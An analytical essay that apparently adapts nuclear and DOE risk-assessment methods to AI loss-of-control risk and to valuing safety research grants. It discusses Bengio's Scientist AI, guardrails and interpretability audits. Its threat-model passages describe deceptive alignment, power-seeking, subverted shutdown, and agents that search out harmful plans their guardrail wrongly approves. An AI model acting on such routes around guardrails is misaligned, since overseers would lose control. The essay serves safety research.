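They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. The guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 critical messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences.

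Bengio and colleagues point out that the number in the example is only an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example is reassuring largely because it treats the errors as independent. A predictor with one mistaken belief, say that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one predictor in a million has that belief, R_shell is at least one in a million, however many errors the harm requires. A C_bad of 100,000 would then raise the limit to 10%. Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad yet.

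Researchers could test the claim by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those that fit the objective about equally well. The search could refute the claim by finding many, but it couldn't prove the claim by finding none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so its explanations may be incomplete. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an online critique, raises practical and theoretical doubts about the method and predicts that it would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents.

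The safety case gives a plausible reason to think hidden goals would be rarer in a predictor than in today's agents, but it doesn't justify assigning them a probability of zero.

### Agents built around a predictor

Turning a predictor into an agent takes little extra code. A program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal, carries out the one with the highest probability, and repeats. The combined system has a goal even though the predictor still has none.

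Bengio now proposes to do this himself. He told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents, and that his group can build one by also asking whether an action would meet a safety goal. He believes that a modified form of training would give the agent the same guarantees as the predictor. But LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents as a subject of current research and notes that the published safety case doesn't cover them.

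The extension is harder than it may look because an agent searches for effective ways to reach its goal, and these can include harmful plans that a guardrail wrongly approves. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand this sort of search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their predictor doesn't need such a definition because it doesn't search for ways around one, but an agent built on it might.

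The other common objection is that agents would outcompete predictors. Bengio largely agrees about the commercial pressure, calling the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible" (Fortune, 2026). LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, but a full-scale model would cost billions, and critics there feared it would arrive too late to matter.

Bengio replied that a Scientist AI might be more capable than its rivals, because a system that learns what causes what should cope better with unfamiliar situations. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, because AI companies would then have a strong reason to invest in the approach. Bengio thought the companies didn't yet understand it, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that they were too busy competing to try a different approach. The planned comparison of small models should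 provide some evidence about who is right.

The competition objection is mainly about how many developers would switch, which calls for a separate discount. But it would still apply if every developer switched. They would face the same demand for automated work, and the easiest way to meet it would be to build agents around their predictors.

### Comparing the two models

If every developer replaced its agents with Scientist AI and the predictor worked as intended, the simplest change to the bowtie would be to delete the paths that start with an AI system's own goals: power-seeking, deceptive alignment, value lock-in and subverted shutdown. These paths account for 8.3 percentage points of risk, so deleting them lowers the total from 12.4% to 4.1%, a reduction of 67%.

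This is the same as the audit's ceiling when it covered those four paths, because deleting a path has the same effect as giving it a perfect barrier. The results differ once the analyst adds any paths that the new design creates. Suppose it creates one, in which someone builds an agent around the predictor, with a risk of 0.02. The total rises to 6.1%, and the reduction falls to 6.3 points, or 51%.

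The 0.02 is an invented figure, but writing it out as a path shows what it depends on. For example, someone might build a dangerous agent with probability 0.20, an inspection of the surrounding code might miss the danger with probability 0.40, and the guardrail might fail with probability 0.25:

0.20 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.02

The guardrail's figure is the most doubtful of the three. In Bengio's plan, one model both evaluates the agent's actions and acts as its guardrail. He sees this as an advantage, since an agent that trains together with its guardrail shouldn't learn to trick it. But if the model wrongly rates a plan as harmless, it will make that mistake in both roles. In the worst case, the guardrail never stops a dangerous agent, the path carries 0.08 of risk, and full adoption lowers the total by only 0.3 points.

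If developers used the predictor as a guardrail for today's agents and changed nothing else, it would be an ordinary new barrier and wouldn't need a second model. On the same four paths, it would at least match the 6.3-point reduction if it failed no more than 24% of the time. Adding this to the result for full adoption would double-count, since both remove risk from the same paths.

### Is each deletion justified?

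For the predictor alone, power-seeking is the easiest path to delete, because a system that pursues no goals has no use for money or computing power. An agent built around the predictor might have a use for both. In the new model, power-seeking, deception and resistance to shutdown could all begin when someone builds a dangerous agent. These three old paths would then partly merge into the new one, so keeping them as separate paths too would count some risk twice.

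The deceptive alignment path should probably stay, with a lower probability. Suppose training produces a deceptive predictor with probability 0.02, a tenth of the bowtie's figure for deceptive alignment. If all three barriers on the path remained, its risk would also fall by nine-tenths, from 2.7 percentage points to 0.27. But two of them, corrigibility training and scalable alignment, are ways of training agents to behave well, and the new training method replaces them. If only interpretability and monitoring remain, with a failure probability of 0.5, the path's risk is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, a reduction of 63%.

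In the bowtie, value lock-in means that people can no longer correct an AI system's goals. That form of lock-in disappears with a predictor, but whoever sets the predictor's starting assumptions may influence every answer. Bengio and colleagues do not rule out that someone could choose the assumptions or the data so that honest calculation leads to harmful results.

Subverted shutdown is the most practical of the four. The predictor keeps no memory between questions and would have no reason to resist being switched off. But if thousands of agents relied on it as their guardrail, switching it off would either stop them all or leave them unsupervised. Operators might therefore hesitate to switch it off even after finding a fault.

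The two remaining paths may also change. A research tool that speeds up science could also speed up AI research, making runaway self-improvement more likely. Misuse would split into at least two paths. Someone might ask the predictor for dangerous knowledge, or remove the guardrail and deliberately release an agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now considers people using AI to seize power more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent accidental loss of control.

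The last column of this table combines some of these changes. It raises the probabilities of self-improvement and misuse to the top of the preprint's ranges, 0.20 and 0.15, and includes the deceptive predictor:

| Path | Old design | Four paths deleted | One path added | More cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| Power-seeking | 1.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
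| Deceptive alignment | 2.70 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Value lock-in | 1.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subverted shutdown | 2.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious misuse | 2.48 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 3.71 |
| Agent built around the predictor | – | – | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Total risk (%)** | **12.44** | **4.10** | **6.10** | **8.87** |
| **Reduction** | – | **67%** | **51%** | **29%** |

None of the new inputs was measured. The table shows that a few reasonable doubts about the deletions can matter more than the new path itself, and that the design could still be worth a great deal after an analyst accounts for those doubts.

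### Why new reactors need their own list of accidents

Even the cautious version is an edited copy of the old bowtie. Nuclear engineers have learned to be wary of adapting old risk models to reactors that aren't cooled by ordinary water. In a light-water reactor, the standard type, the water is under high pressure, so a broken pipe can quickly empty the cooling system. A sodium-cooled reactor runs at close to atmospheric pressure and largely avoids that accident, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. Deleting the pipe breaks from a light-water reactor's fault tree would not add an entry for a sodium fire. Such a fire happened in 1995 at Monju, a sodium-cooled reactor in Japan, when the housing of a temperature sensor broke and several hundred kilograms of sodium leaked out.

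For new reactor designs that still use ordinary water, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how to adapt the industry standard for existing plants. For other designs, the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), a trial-use guide, endorses a separate standard, with some exceptions. That standard has its own requirements for identifying the events that start each path, called initiating events, and for working out which sequences could follow.

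The unwanted outcome in a risk model may also need to change. The older standard focuses on core damage and large early releases of radioactive material, but core damage has no obvious meaning for a molten salt reactor whose fuel is already liquid. The newer standard includes requirements for estimating what would escape from the plant and what harm it would do. Analysts can apply these requirements to very different designs.

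The bowtie has a similar problem. Its unwanted event is losing control of AI "with autonomous strategic agency", which a predictor on its own doesn't have, so part of the 67% reduction is true by definition. People might still hand more and more decisions to a predictor until they could no longer manage without it, and that would not count as a loss of control in the bowtie. A fair comparison needs an outcome that either design could cause, such as people permanently losing the ability to make or reverse important decisions.

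With that outcome in mind, an analyst can take the new system apart and ask how each part could lead to it. The safety case is a useful place to start, because Bengio and colleagues openly list many of the problems that it doesn't solve:

| Part of the new system | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Data relabelling | The software records a false claim as an observed fact, and the error affects many related answers |
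| Starting assumptions and data | Someone chooses them to favour a particular result |
| Predictor | It underestimates a hazard that the data barely cover, so the guardrail approves a harmful action |
| Guardrail | Answers that are acceptable one at a time add up to serious harm, or it withholds an answer when doing nothing is dangerous |
| Surrounding code | It chooses actions by their predicted success, which makes the whole system an agent |
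| Several predictors together | They respond to each other's forecasts in ways that nobody has analysed |

A forecast can also change what it describes. Suppose a widely trusted predictor announces that a bank has a 5% chance of failing. Customers leave their money in the bank, and it survives. If the predictor had announced 90%, they would have rushed to withdraw their savings and the bank would probably have failed. Either forecast could be accurate once it is public, so accuracy alone can't settle which one to publish. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system about an imaginary world in which its predictions have no influence. In the 2026 design, the surrounding code chooses between such forecasts by rules that people can inspect. Someone has to write those rules and could write them badly, which is a failure the current bowtie doesn't include.

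Some hazards appear only when every company adopts a safeguard. If they all use the same predictor as a guardrail, one blind spot could let harmful actions through at every company at once. Companies today use different models and monitors, which probably have at least some different weaknesses.

### Building the second model

An analyst comparing two designs can work through these steps:

1. Choose an unwanted outcome that both designs could cause, and use the same time period for both.
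2. Describe what people would actually run, including the surrounding code, the tools it can reach and the people in charge of it. "A predictor" is not a complete description.
3. Search for hazards forwards from each part of the new system and backwards from the outcome. Some of the people searching should not have seen the old model.
4. Decide whether each old path disappears, becomes rarer, stays the same, becomes more common or merges with another. Write down the mechanism and the evidence for it.
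5. Estimate the barriers again on every path that remains, because some will no longer exist and others may now share a cause of failure.
6. Search the old design again with the same effort. Otherwise a thorough search of the new design could make it look worse only because someone looked harder.
7. Calculate both totals, and report how much undiscovered risk in the new design would cancel the gain. In the 51% case, this is 6.3 points.

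The clearest sign of a bad second model is that it includes no new failure modes for the new design. Sodium, phosgene-based pesticide production and chlorofluorocarbons all introduced new failure modes, and a system that changes how people use AI throughout the economy probably will too. The model is also suspect if every change lowers the risk, or if old barriers keep their old failure probabilities even though what they guard against has changed.

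A subtler fault is to delete paths on the evidence of the design's own specification. LawZero is trying to build a predictor that has no goals, so an analyst who deletes four paths because the predictor has none is assuming that the research has already succeeded. The analyst can keep that assumption if they later apply a separate discount for the chance of success, but should then label the result as the value of a working design. The second model will also need revising as evidence arrives. The NRC requires some reactor operators to upgrade their risk assessments every four years, but a model of a design that nobody has yet built should be revised as soon as the first experimental results are available.

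## Discounting for the chance that the research succeeds and is used

An interpretability audit can lower risk only once it exists and companies use it. A funder pays for something less certain, because the project could fail, finish too late, or produce a tool that nobody adopts. Even if it succeeds, another team might have built the same tool anyway. One formula covers all of this:

Value of a project = (p₁ − p₀) × a × ΔR

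- ΔR is the risk that the finished safeguard would remove if every developer used it.
- a is the share of that reduction that the expected level of adoption would deliver.
- p₁ is the chance that a working safeguard is ready in time if the project goes ahead, and p₀ is the chance if it doesn't.

The audit would remove an estimated 2.6 percentage points (2.64 before rounding), after allowing for overlap with earlier barriers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adoption would deliver half of this reduction and that a grant raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.33. The grant is then worth 0.03 × 0.5 × 2.64 = 0.040 points. Counting the whole 0.33 instead of the 0.03 increase would give 0.44 points, eleven times too much.

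Some projects change adoption or the quality of the safeguard as well as the chance of success. The value of such a project is the difference between p × a × ΔR with it and without it. For example, a campaign to make audits a standard contract term might leave the chance of success at 0.30 but raise a from 0.5 to 0.6. It would be worth 0.30 × 0.1 × 2.64 = 0.079 points, twice as much as the technical grant.

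### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, an advisory body, for similar estimates for energy research, to help decide which Department of Energy (DOE) programmes to expand or cut. The Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005) set out a method, and the *Phase Two* report (2007) applied it to six programmes. DOE's own estimates assumed that each programme would meet its goals. In the Council's method, panels of experts drew a decision tree that splits first on whether DOE funds the research, then on how far the research gets, and then on whether the result is adopted in the market.

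The 2007 study illustrates this with invented figures for a programme on efficient lighting:

| Efficiency that US industry reaches | Chance with DOE funding | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 150 lumens per watt | 10% | 0% |
| 100 lumens per watt | 50% | 30% |
| No improvement | 40% | 70% |

Allowing for possible advances in other countries, the expected benefit to the United States is $3,136 million with the programme and $2,323 million without it. The programme's own contribution is the difference, $813 million, or just over a quarter of the total.

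The comparison also has to be with what people would otherwise use. The study argues that an analyst should compare a new kind of lamp with the next generation of compact fluorescent lamps, not with the lamps already in shops. Without an interpretability audit, an AI company might likewise adopt a cheap behavioural test. If that test removed 20% of the risk on the audit's three paths, or 1.2 points, and the audit replaced it, the audit would add only 1.4 points. The grant's value would fall from 0.040 to 0.021.

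Some projects only speed up work that would have happened anyway. Suppose the audit is certain to arrive and a grant brings it forward by three years. If the risk is spread evenly over the 44 years to 2070, the grant is worth 3/44 × 0.5 × 2.64 = 0.09 points. If all the risk falls in the next ten years, and the audit arrives within that time, the grant is worth 0.40 points. The bowtie gives only a total up to 2070, so an analyst would need a separate estimate of when the risk is greatest.

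Subtracting the value of the alternative can make a respectable programme look poor. In the 2007 results, the National Research Council estimated that DOE's work on distributed energy (small generators close to their users) would bring $57 million in economic benefit in the main scenario and cost $205 million to complete. It estimated that research on hybrid cars would bring at least $5.9 billion and cost $567 million. Some of the panels doubted their estimates because they lacked good information about parts of the programmes.

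The next dollar may add little to a good programme if the first few grants have already paid for most of what it can achieve. For this reason, the National Research Council's *Conclusions and Recommendations* rejects the ratio of a programme's total benefits to its total costs as a guide to dividing a budget. It advises DOE to recalculate the decision tree at a second level of funding and take the difference between the two results. The term p₁ − p₀ is the equivalent difference for a single grant.

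### Partial success

Using a single probability of success is often too crude. The 2005 panels found that DOE tended to set goals it was unlikely to meet. According to the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the carbon capture and storage programme would have been worth $120 billion if it met its goals in full and on schedule, but its expected benefit was $35 billion. Ignoring partial success, on the other hand, understates the benefit. The lighting panel thought that reaching 100 lumens per watt would have about the same expected benefit as reaching the official goal of 150.

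The audit's range of failure probabilities gave reductions of 4.3, 2.6 and 0.8 points. An analyst could treat these as three levels of success, again with invented chances:

| Result of the research | Risk removed if every developer used it | Chance without the grant | Chance with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong audit | 4.3 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Moderate audit | 2.6 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Weak audit | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
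| No usable audit | 0 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The chance of at least a moderate audit still rises from 0.30 to 0.33. But with adoption at 0.5, the grant is now worth 0.068 points instead of 0.040, mostly because it makes a weak audit more likely. This is a gain only if companies treat a weak audit as weak. If they relied on it and dropped a better check, the risk could increase.

### Why half adoption may remove far less than half the risk

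Getting the research used may be harder than making it succeed. According to the 2007 study, the risk that the market rejects a fairly specific technology can be greater than the risk that the research fails. Its examples are a new catalyst, which can go straight into an existing reactor, and a hydrogen car, which may need a whole new fuel network. An audit that runs overnight on a finished model would be like the catalyst, while one that needs outside experts, full access and someone with the power to delay a release would be closer to the hydrogen car.

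Regulation can raise or lower the chance that research is used. Mandatory audits would increase adoption, but the study also describes how unexpectedly strict limits on diesel emissions made research aimed at more modest limits obsolete. A law requiring continuous monitoring could likewise make a tool built for pre-release audits obsolete.

The adoption factor, a, has to measure the adopters' share of the risk, not their share of companies. Suppose the developers who adopt the audit build half of all AI systems but account for only a fifth of the risk, because they were already more careful than the rest. Then a is 0.2, and the grant is worth 0.016 points. If the audit slows releases, customers may move to developers who don't use it, which would lower a further.

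A second reason is that one uncontrolled system could be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose the threat is real and each of ten developers independently has a 50% chance of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If five of them adopt a perfect safeguard, the chance is still 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, so half adoption removes only 3% of the risk. If each developer's chance were 1% instead, the same adoption would remove almost half of the risk. Half adoption therefore removes a smaller share of the risk when each developer is more likely to lose control.

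Low adoption may matter less when a few developers create most of the risk. If two companies built all the systems capable of causing a catastrophe, their use of the audit might deliver nearly the full benefit even if hundreds of smaller developers ignored it.

### Comparing the audit with a rival grant

Now suppose another team wants money to improve scalable alignment, which is already a barrier in the bowtie. Its grant would raise by 0.10 the chance of cutting that barrier's failure probability from 0.45 to 0.40. The barrier has a Birnbaum importance of 0.129, so the improvement would remove 0.05 × 12.9 = 0.65 points:

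| | Audit | Scalable alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed if the research succeeds (points) | 2.64 | 0.65 |
| Adoption factor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Increase in the chance of success | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| **Value of the grant (points)** | **0.040** | **0.065** |

The second grant is worth more, although the improvement it pays for would remove only a quarter as much risk as the audit. This comparison is fair only if 0.40 is the average failure probability across all developers, including those that haven't adopted the new method. If 0.40 applies only to developers that use the method, the grant's value must be discounted by its own adoption factor. With a factor of 0.5, its value falls to 0.032, which is less than the audit's.

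A funder who can afford both has to allow for overlap, because the two reduce risk on some of the same paths. NASA engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed a tool called Defect Detection and Prevention for this kind of problem. According to *Defect Detection and Prevention (DDP)* (Feather, 2008), they first used it to plan hardware inspections and tests, and later for many other decisions about spacecraft. *Evaluating the residual risks of infusing new technologies into NASA missions* (Cornford and Hicks, 2000) describes how it is used to judge the risk that remains when a mission adopts a new technology.

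*Optimizing the Design of Spacecraft Systems using risk as currency* (Cornford, Dunphy and Feather, 2002) explains how the method works. Experts list a mission's objectives, the problems that could arise, and the measures engineers could take against them. They score how much each problem would harm each objective and how well each measure would prevent or detect each problem. The software then calculates the remaining risk and the total cost for any set of measures. It also gives each measure a "solo" score for the risk it would remove by itself and a "delta" score for the risk it would remove beyond what the measures already chosen remove.

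The audit's solo score is 2.64 points. Its delta score is 2.50 once better alignment training has cut the risk on two of the audit's three paths. This loss is small, but it would be much larger if two projects both aimed to build an audit.

Choosing the best set of measures under a cost limit is harder than scoring a single set. A typical mission might have 100 possible measures, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. No computer could check them all, so the software uses a genetic algorithm, which makes small random changes to the best sets it has found and keeps the improvements. A funder with ten proposals has only 1,024 possible sets and can check every one in a spreadsheet.

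The NASA method still needs two changes before it suits research grants. It multiplies the effects of different measures, so, like the bowtie, it makes the doubtful assumption that they are independent. It also treats a measure as available once someone has selected it, so a funder would have to add the chances that the research succeeds and is adopted. Cornford and colleagues left uncertainty about the effectiveness scores to future work. *Energy sector portfolio analysis with uncertainty* describes related gaps in DOE's analyses, which historically studied most research projects in isolation and gave little weight to uncertainty.

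### Where an unfinished safeguard belongs in the risk model

Nuclear engineers expect an operating plant's risk assessment to describe the plant as its owners have built and run it. They can study a possible improvement in a separate what-if version of the model. The NRC's draft study of FLEX did this by keeping the 2012 plant as its baseline.

The rule matters because people use the baseline to decide what is safe today. Suppose an analyst gave the audit partial credit in the bowtie, with a 0.30 chance of success and an adoption factor of 0.5. The total would fall from 12.4% to 12.0%. A regulator might respond by relaxing compute controls until the controls' failure probability rose from 0.40 to about 0.43, which would bring the total back to 12.4%. If the research then failed, the actual total would be 12.8%.

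An analyst can treat an unfinished safeguard in three ways:

| Treatment | Result for the audit | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit it until someone has demonstrated it | 12.4% | Claims about present safety | Gives new research no value |
| Include it with a probability | 12.0% on average | Choosing between grants | Credits protection that may never exist |
| Report it as a separate scenario | 12.4% now; 11.1% if it succeeds and adoption delivers half the benefit | Planning and public explanation | Readers may forget how unlikely it is |

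For funders, the best approach is to combine the last two. They can leave the baseline unchanged, add the safeguard to a copy of the model, and apply the probabilities only when comparing grants. An average makes sense for someone who funds many projects, even though none of the possible outcomes is 12.0%. It makes much less sense for a regulator, who has to keep people safe whether or not the research works.

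The bowtie complicates this because its failure probabilities may already reflect some progress before 2070. The analyst should therefore list the safeguards included in the baseline. The baseline also differs from the future without the grant. In the example, the baseline has no audit, but there is a 0.30 chance of one even without the grant.

The National Research Council's panels gave probabilities for technical success and market acceptance, but calculated the benefits separately for a reference scenario, one with high oil and gas prices, and one with limits on carbon emissions. The Council discouraged panels from giving probabilities to the scenarios because three scenarios can't represent every possible future and policymakers might care about one in particular. Carbon storage, for instance, had value only in the scenario with carbon limits.

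An AI funder could do the same for futures with and without a law requiring audits. If the adoption factor were 0.9 with the law and 0.2 without it, the grant would be worth 0.071 or 0.016 points, respectively. Showing both values is more informative than showing an average, but the funder still has to judge how likely the law is. Valuing the alignment grant at 0.065 and choosing it over the audit already implies some view of that likelihood.

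### Estimating how much a grant raises the chance of success

The hardest number to estimate is usually p₁ − p₀. Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed it in *how to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Planners can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but they know far less about how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor, so they can't calculate its benefits and costs in the usual way. For such problems, Cotton-Barratt uses simple models that start from ignorance about the difficulty, because people who decide without a model still judge the odds implicitly.

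In the simplest model of this kind, every doubling of total effort is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. If each doubling adds d to the chance of success, other people will spend E before the deadline, and the grant adds x, then:

p₁ − p₀ = d × log₂((E + x) / E)

Suppose d is 0.10 and other funders will spend $100 million on audits. A $5 million grant would then raise the chance of success by 0.10 × log₂(1.05) = 0.007. Raising the chance by 0.03, as in the worked example, would take about $23 million. If the audit team claimed that increase but asked for only $5 million, its claim would be more than four times the model's estimate, and the team should have to explain the difference.

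One good explanation would be that the team's approach is neglected. If others were going to spend only $5 million on it, the same grant would double the effort and add the full 0.10. But a funder should check why so few people work on it, because d may be lower for an approach that experts have considered and rejected. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) extends this idea into a formula for the expected benefit per dollar of research.

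The doubling rule can't hold forever, because enough doublings would push the chance of success above 1, and no amount of money will solve some problems. It also treats all spending as equally productive, although one exceptional researcher may achieve more than a large, ordinary team. It is still a useful check on a claim that would otherwise have no support.

Past failures are also evidence, but a failure may mean either that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models someone who faces this ambiguity while dividing a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. In this model, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If one interpretability tool fails to find hidden goals, a funder should therefore become much less confident in that tool and somewhat less confident in audits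 generally.

### Why the ranges should be wide

An estimate of the chance that research will succeed can become outdated within months. Probes improved suddenly during 2026, and a forecaster who had taken their early failure as a sign that the problem was hard would have given this later success a very low chance.

Forecasts of research can also be too optimistic. The National Research Council reports that several of the 2007 panels concluded that DOE's programmes had a very small chance of meeting their technical goals on schedule. Some of the budgets were too small for the goals. People who run a programme have reasons to be optimistic about it, so their estimates shouldn't be the only ones used.

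Separate scenarios may not cover the real uncertainty either. The 2005 study assumed that oil would cost about $24 a barrel in 2012 in its reference scenario and $33 in its high-price scenario, in 2002 dollars. The actual price was above $90, which is still more than twice the "high" figure after adjusting for inflation. The study also assumed that natural gas would cost $3.92 per thousand cubic feet in the reference scenario and $4.53 in the high-price one, but US producers received less than $3 because hydraulic fracturing had added so much supply.

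AI systems that can do research themselves also complicate the estimate, because they affect several parts of the formula at once and could make a safety grant more or less valuable. They could help other teams finish the audit without the grant. If p₀ rose to 0.80 and p₁ to 0.81, the grant would be worth only 0.013 points, even though the audit had become far more likely. AI systems could also make each grant more effective. If the same money raised the chance from 0.50 to 0.60, the grant would be worth 0.13 points. And they could lead to dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time for the audit to be useful.

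A plausible set of ranges for the audit grant might be:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of success | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Adoption factor | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Risk removed if every developer used it (points) | 0.8 | 2.64 | 4.3 |
| **Value of the grant (points)** | **0.0004** | **0.040** | **0.28** |

The highest value is almost 700 times the lowest, but all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges at once. If the inputs are independent and each range covers about 90% of the possibilities on a logarithmic scale, the top of a 90% range for the result is roughly 50 times the bottom. But someone who is too optimistic about the research is probably too optimistic about adoption as well, so the true range is likely to be wider. The gap between 0.040 and 0.065 in the comparison with the alignment grant is tiny beside either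 the 50-fold or the 700-fold range.

### Long shots

Multiplying a tiny chance by a huge benefit can put almost any ambitious proposal at the top of the ranking. An applicant who promises to solve alignment completely, with full adoption, can claim all 12.4 points of risk in the bowtie. The project would then match the audit grant if it raised the chance of success by only about 0.3 percentage points. If the real increase were 0.03 percentage points, the project would be worth 0.004 points of risk and rank far below the audit. Nobody can reliably tell these two increases apart, so the ranking depends on a number that the applicant can more or less choose.

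There are too few past results to determine the chance of success. If 20 comparable research agendas had all failed, the Jeffreys formula would still give the next one a 2.4% chance. Lowering the estimate to 0.3% would take about 160 failures and no successes, and there have not been 160 comparable attempts to solve alignment. Even with that many, the formula would estimate the total chance of success, not how much one grant increases it.

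An extreme form of this problem is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify paying. The stranger can always make up for being less believable by promising more. In the bowtie, however, no project can remove more than 12.4 points, so a proposal that raises the chance of success by less than 0.3 percentage points can't beat the audit, however large its claimed benefit. Counting the lives at stake doesn't change this, because it multiplies the value of both projects by the same amount. It does matter when a funder compares AI safety with a different cause, such as preventing malaria.

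The claimed benefit deserves as much scrutiny as the probability of success. Solving alignment would leave the misuse path in place, which lowers the maximum benefit to 10.0 points, and full adoption is unlikely. The applicant can also break the probability into stages. If a project needs four breakthroughs in a row, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is 0.8%. Listing the stages makes the estimate easier to criticise, but it can make the estimate too low if the analyst overlooks other routes to the same result.

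Some long shots are still worth funding. The National Academies describe a panel that gave DOE's most ambitious goals for fuel cell vehicles a very low chance of success but expected the programme's economic benefits to be well above its costs. Public money often goes to such research because private investors avoid it. A funder could also support many long shots at once. If 100 independent projects each had a 0.3% chance of success, there would be a 26% chance that at least one succeeded.

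But a funder who always picks the highest estimates will tend to pick the most exaggerated ones, especially where the estimates are least reliable. Long shots are easier to compare if each applicant names an intermediate result that would be valuable by itself. For example, a project to solve alignment might have a 10% chance of lowering the failure probability of today's scalable alignment methods from 0.45 to 0.44 along the way, when nobody else would have done so. That chance would be worth 0.013 points, more than three times the value of raising the chance of solving alignment by 0.03 percentage points.

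## Valuing research when the right risk model is unknown

The limit of 12.4 percentage points on how much risk any project can remove holds only if the bowtie is right, and the bowtie assumes that barriers fail independently. If the existing barriers on just two of its paths fail together, the total risk is 22.7%. An interpretability audit with a failure probability of 0.3 would then remove 11.5 points if it works where those barriers fail, or 1.4 if it fails along with them. Better estimates of how often each existing barrier fails wouldn't show which of these is correct.

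An analyst can doubt a risk model in three ways, and each needs a different response:

| Kind of doubt | Example in the bowtie | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Do compute controls fail 30% of the time or 50%? | Try the whole range and recalculate |
| Structure | Do monitoring and alignment training fail for the same reasons? | Build rival models and compare them |
| Unlisted paths | Could people lose control in a way that nobody has described? | Favour protection that works without knowing the path |

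### How nuclear regulators handle each kind of doubt

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) covers all three, which it calls parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

Doubt about numbers is the easiest to handle. The analyst gives each input a range, draws from the ranges many times, and usually compares the average result with the regulator's limit. The main mistake is to draw inputs separately when they rest on the same data. Suppose two identical pumps share an unknown failure rate, which is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Multiplying their average rates puts the chance that both fail at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But because the pumps share the same true rate, that chance is either 0.01 or 0.09, which averages 0.05. The bowtie has the same problem if one person's optimism affects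 every estimate. Moving the estimates for all its preventive barriers together gives totals of 6.6% and 20.8%, which average 13.7%, compared with 12.4% when every input takes its most likely value.

The structure of a risk model is uncertain when there are several reasonable ways to model something and none is clearly right. Analysts usually choose one and then check whether a credible alternative would change the decision. Drouin and colleagues require an alternative to have a sound technical basis. Multiplying a failure probability by 2, 5 or 10 shows little unless there is a reason for the factor. Analysts can skip the comparison if experts have adopted a published, peer-reviewed model for the same purpose, but no such model exists for loss of control.

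When only one barrier is in doubt, the analyst can use its risk achievement worth (RAW) to check whether the doubt matters. The analyst divides the highest acceptable total risk by the present total. If the barrier's RAW is below the result, the risk stays within the limit even if the barrier always fails. For example, if a regulator would accept a bowtie total of up to 15%, the threshold is 15 / 12.4 = 1.21. Six of the eleven preventive barriers have a RAW below that, including corrigibility training at 1.14, so doubt about any one of them could not change the regulator's decision.

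The shortcut doesn't work for groups of barriers. The hardware failsafe and the redundant kill switches each fall below 1.21, but if both always failed, the total would be 15.9%. The shortcut also doesn't work for changes to the model's structure. The bowtie has no basic event for "these barriers fail together" that an analyst could set to 1, so the analyst has to change the model's logic and recalculate the total.

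A proposed change can raise new doubts. Drouin and colleagues give the example of relaxing quality requirements for less important equipment, where no accepted model predicts how much less reliable the equipment would become. Similarly, proposing an interpretability audit raises the question of whether it shares the weaknesses of existing barriers.

They also warn that a cautious assumption in one part of a model can hide the importance of another part, especially when people use the model for ranking. A regulator checking whether a limit is met can reasonably assume the worst about every barrier, but a funder who did the same would favour projects on whichever paths had the most pessimistic numbers.

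### Using several models at once

Published AI risk estimates tend to overlook dependencies between events, according to Touzet and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues add that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. An analyst can't estimate every dependency, because ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, and the bowtie's 23 entries form 253. It is more practical to build a few models that differ on the dependencies most likely to matter.

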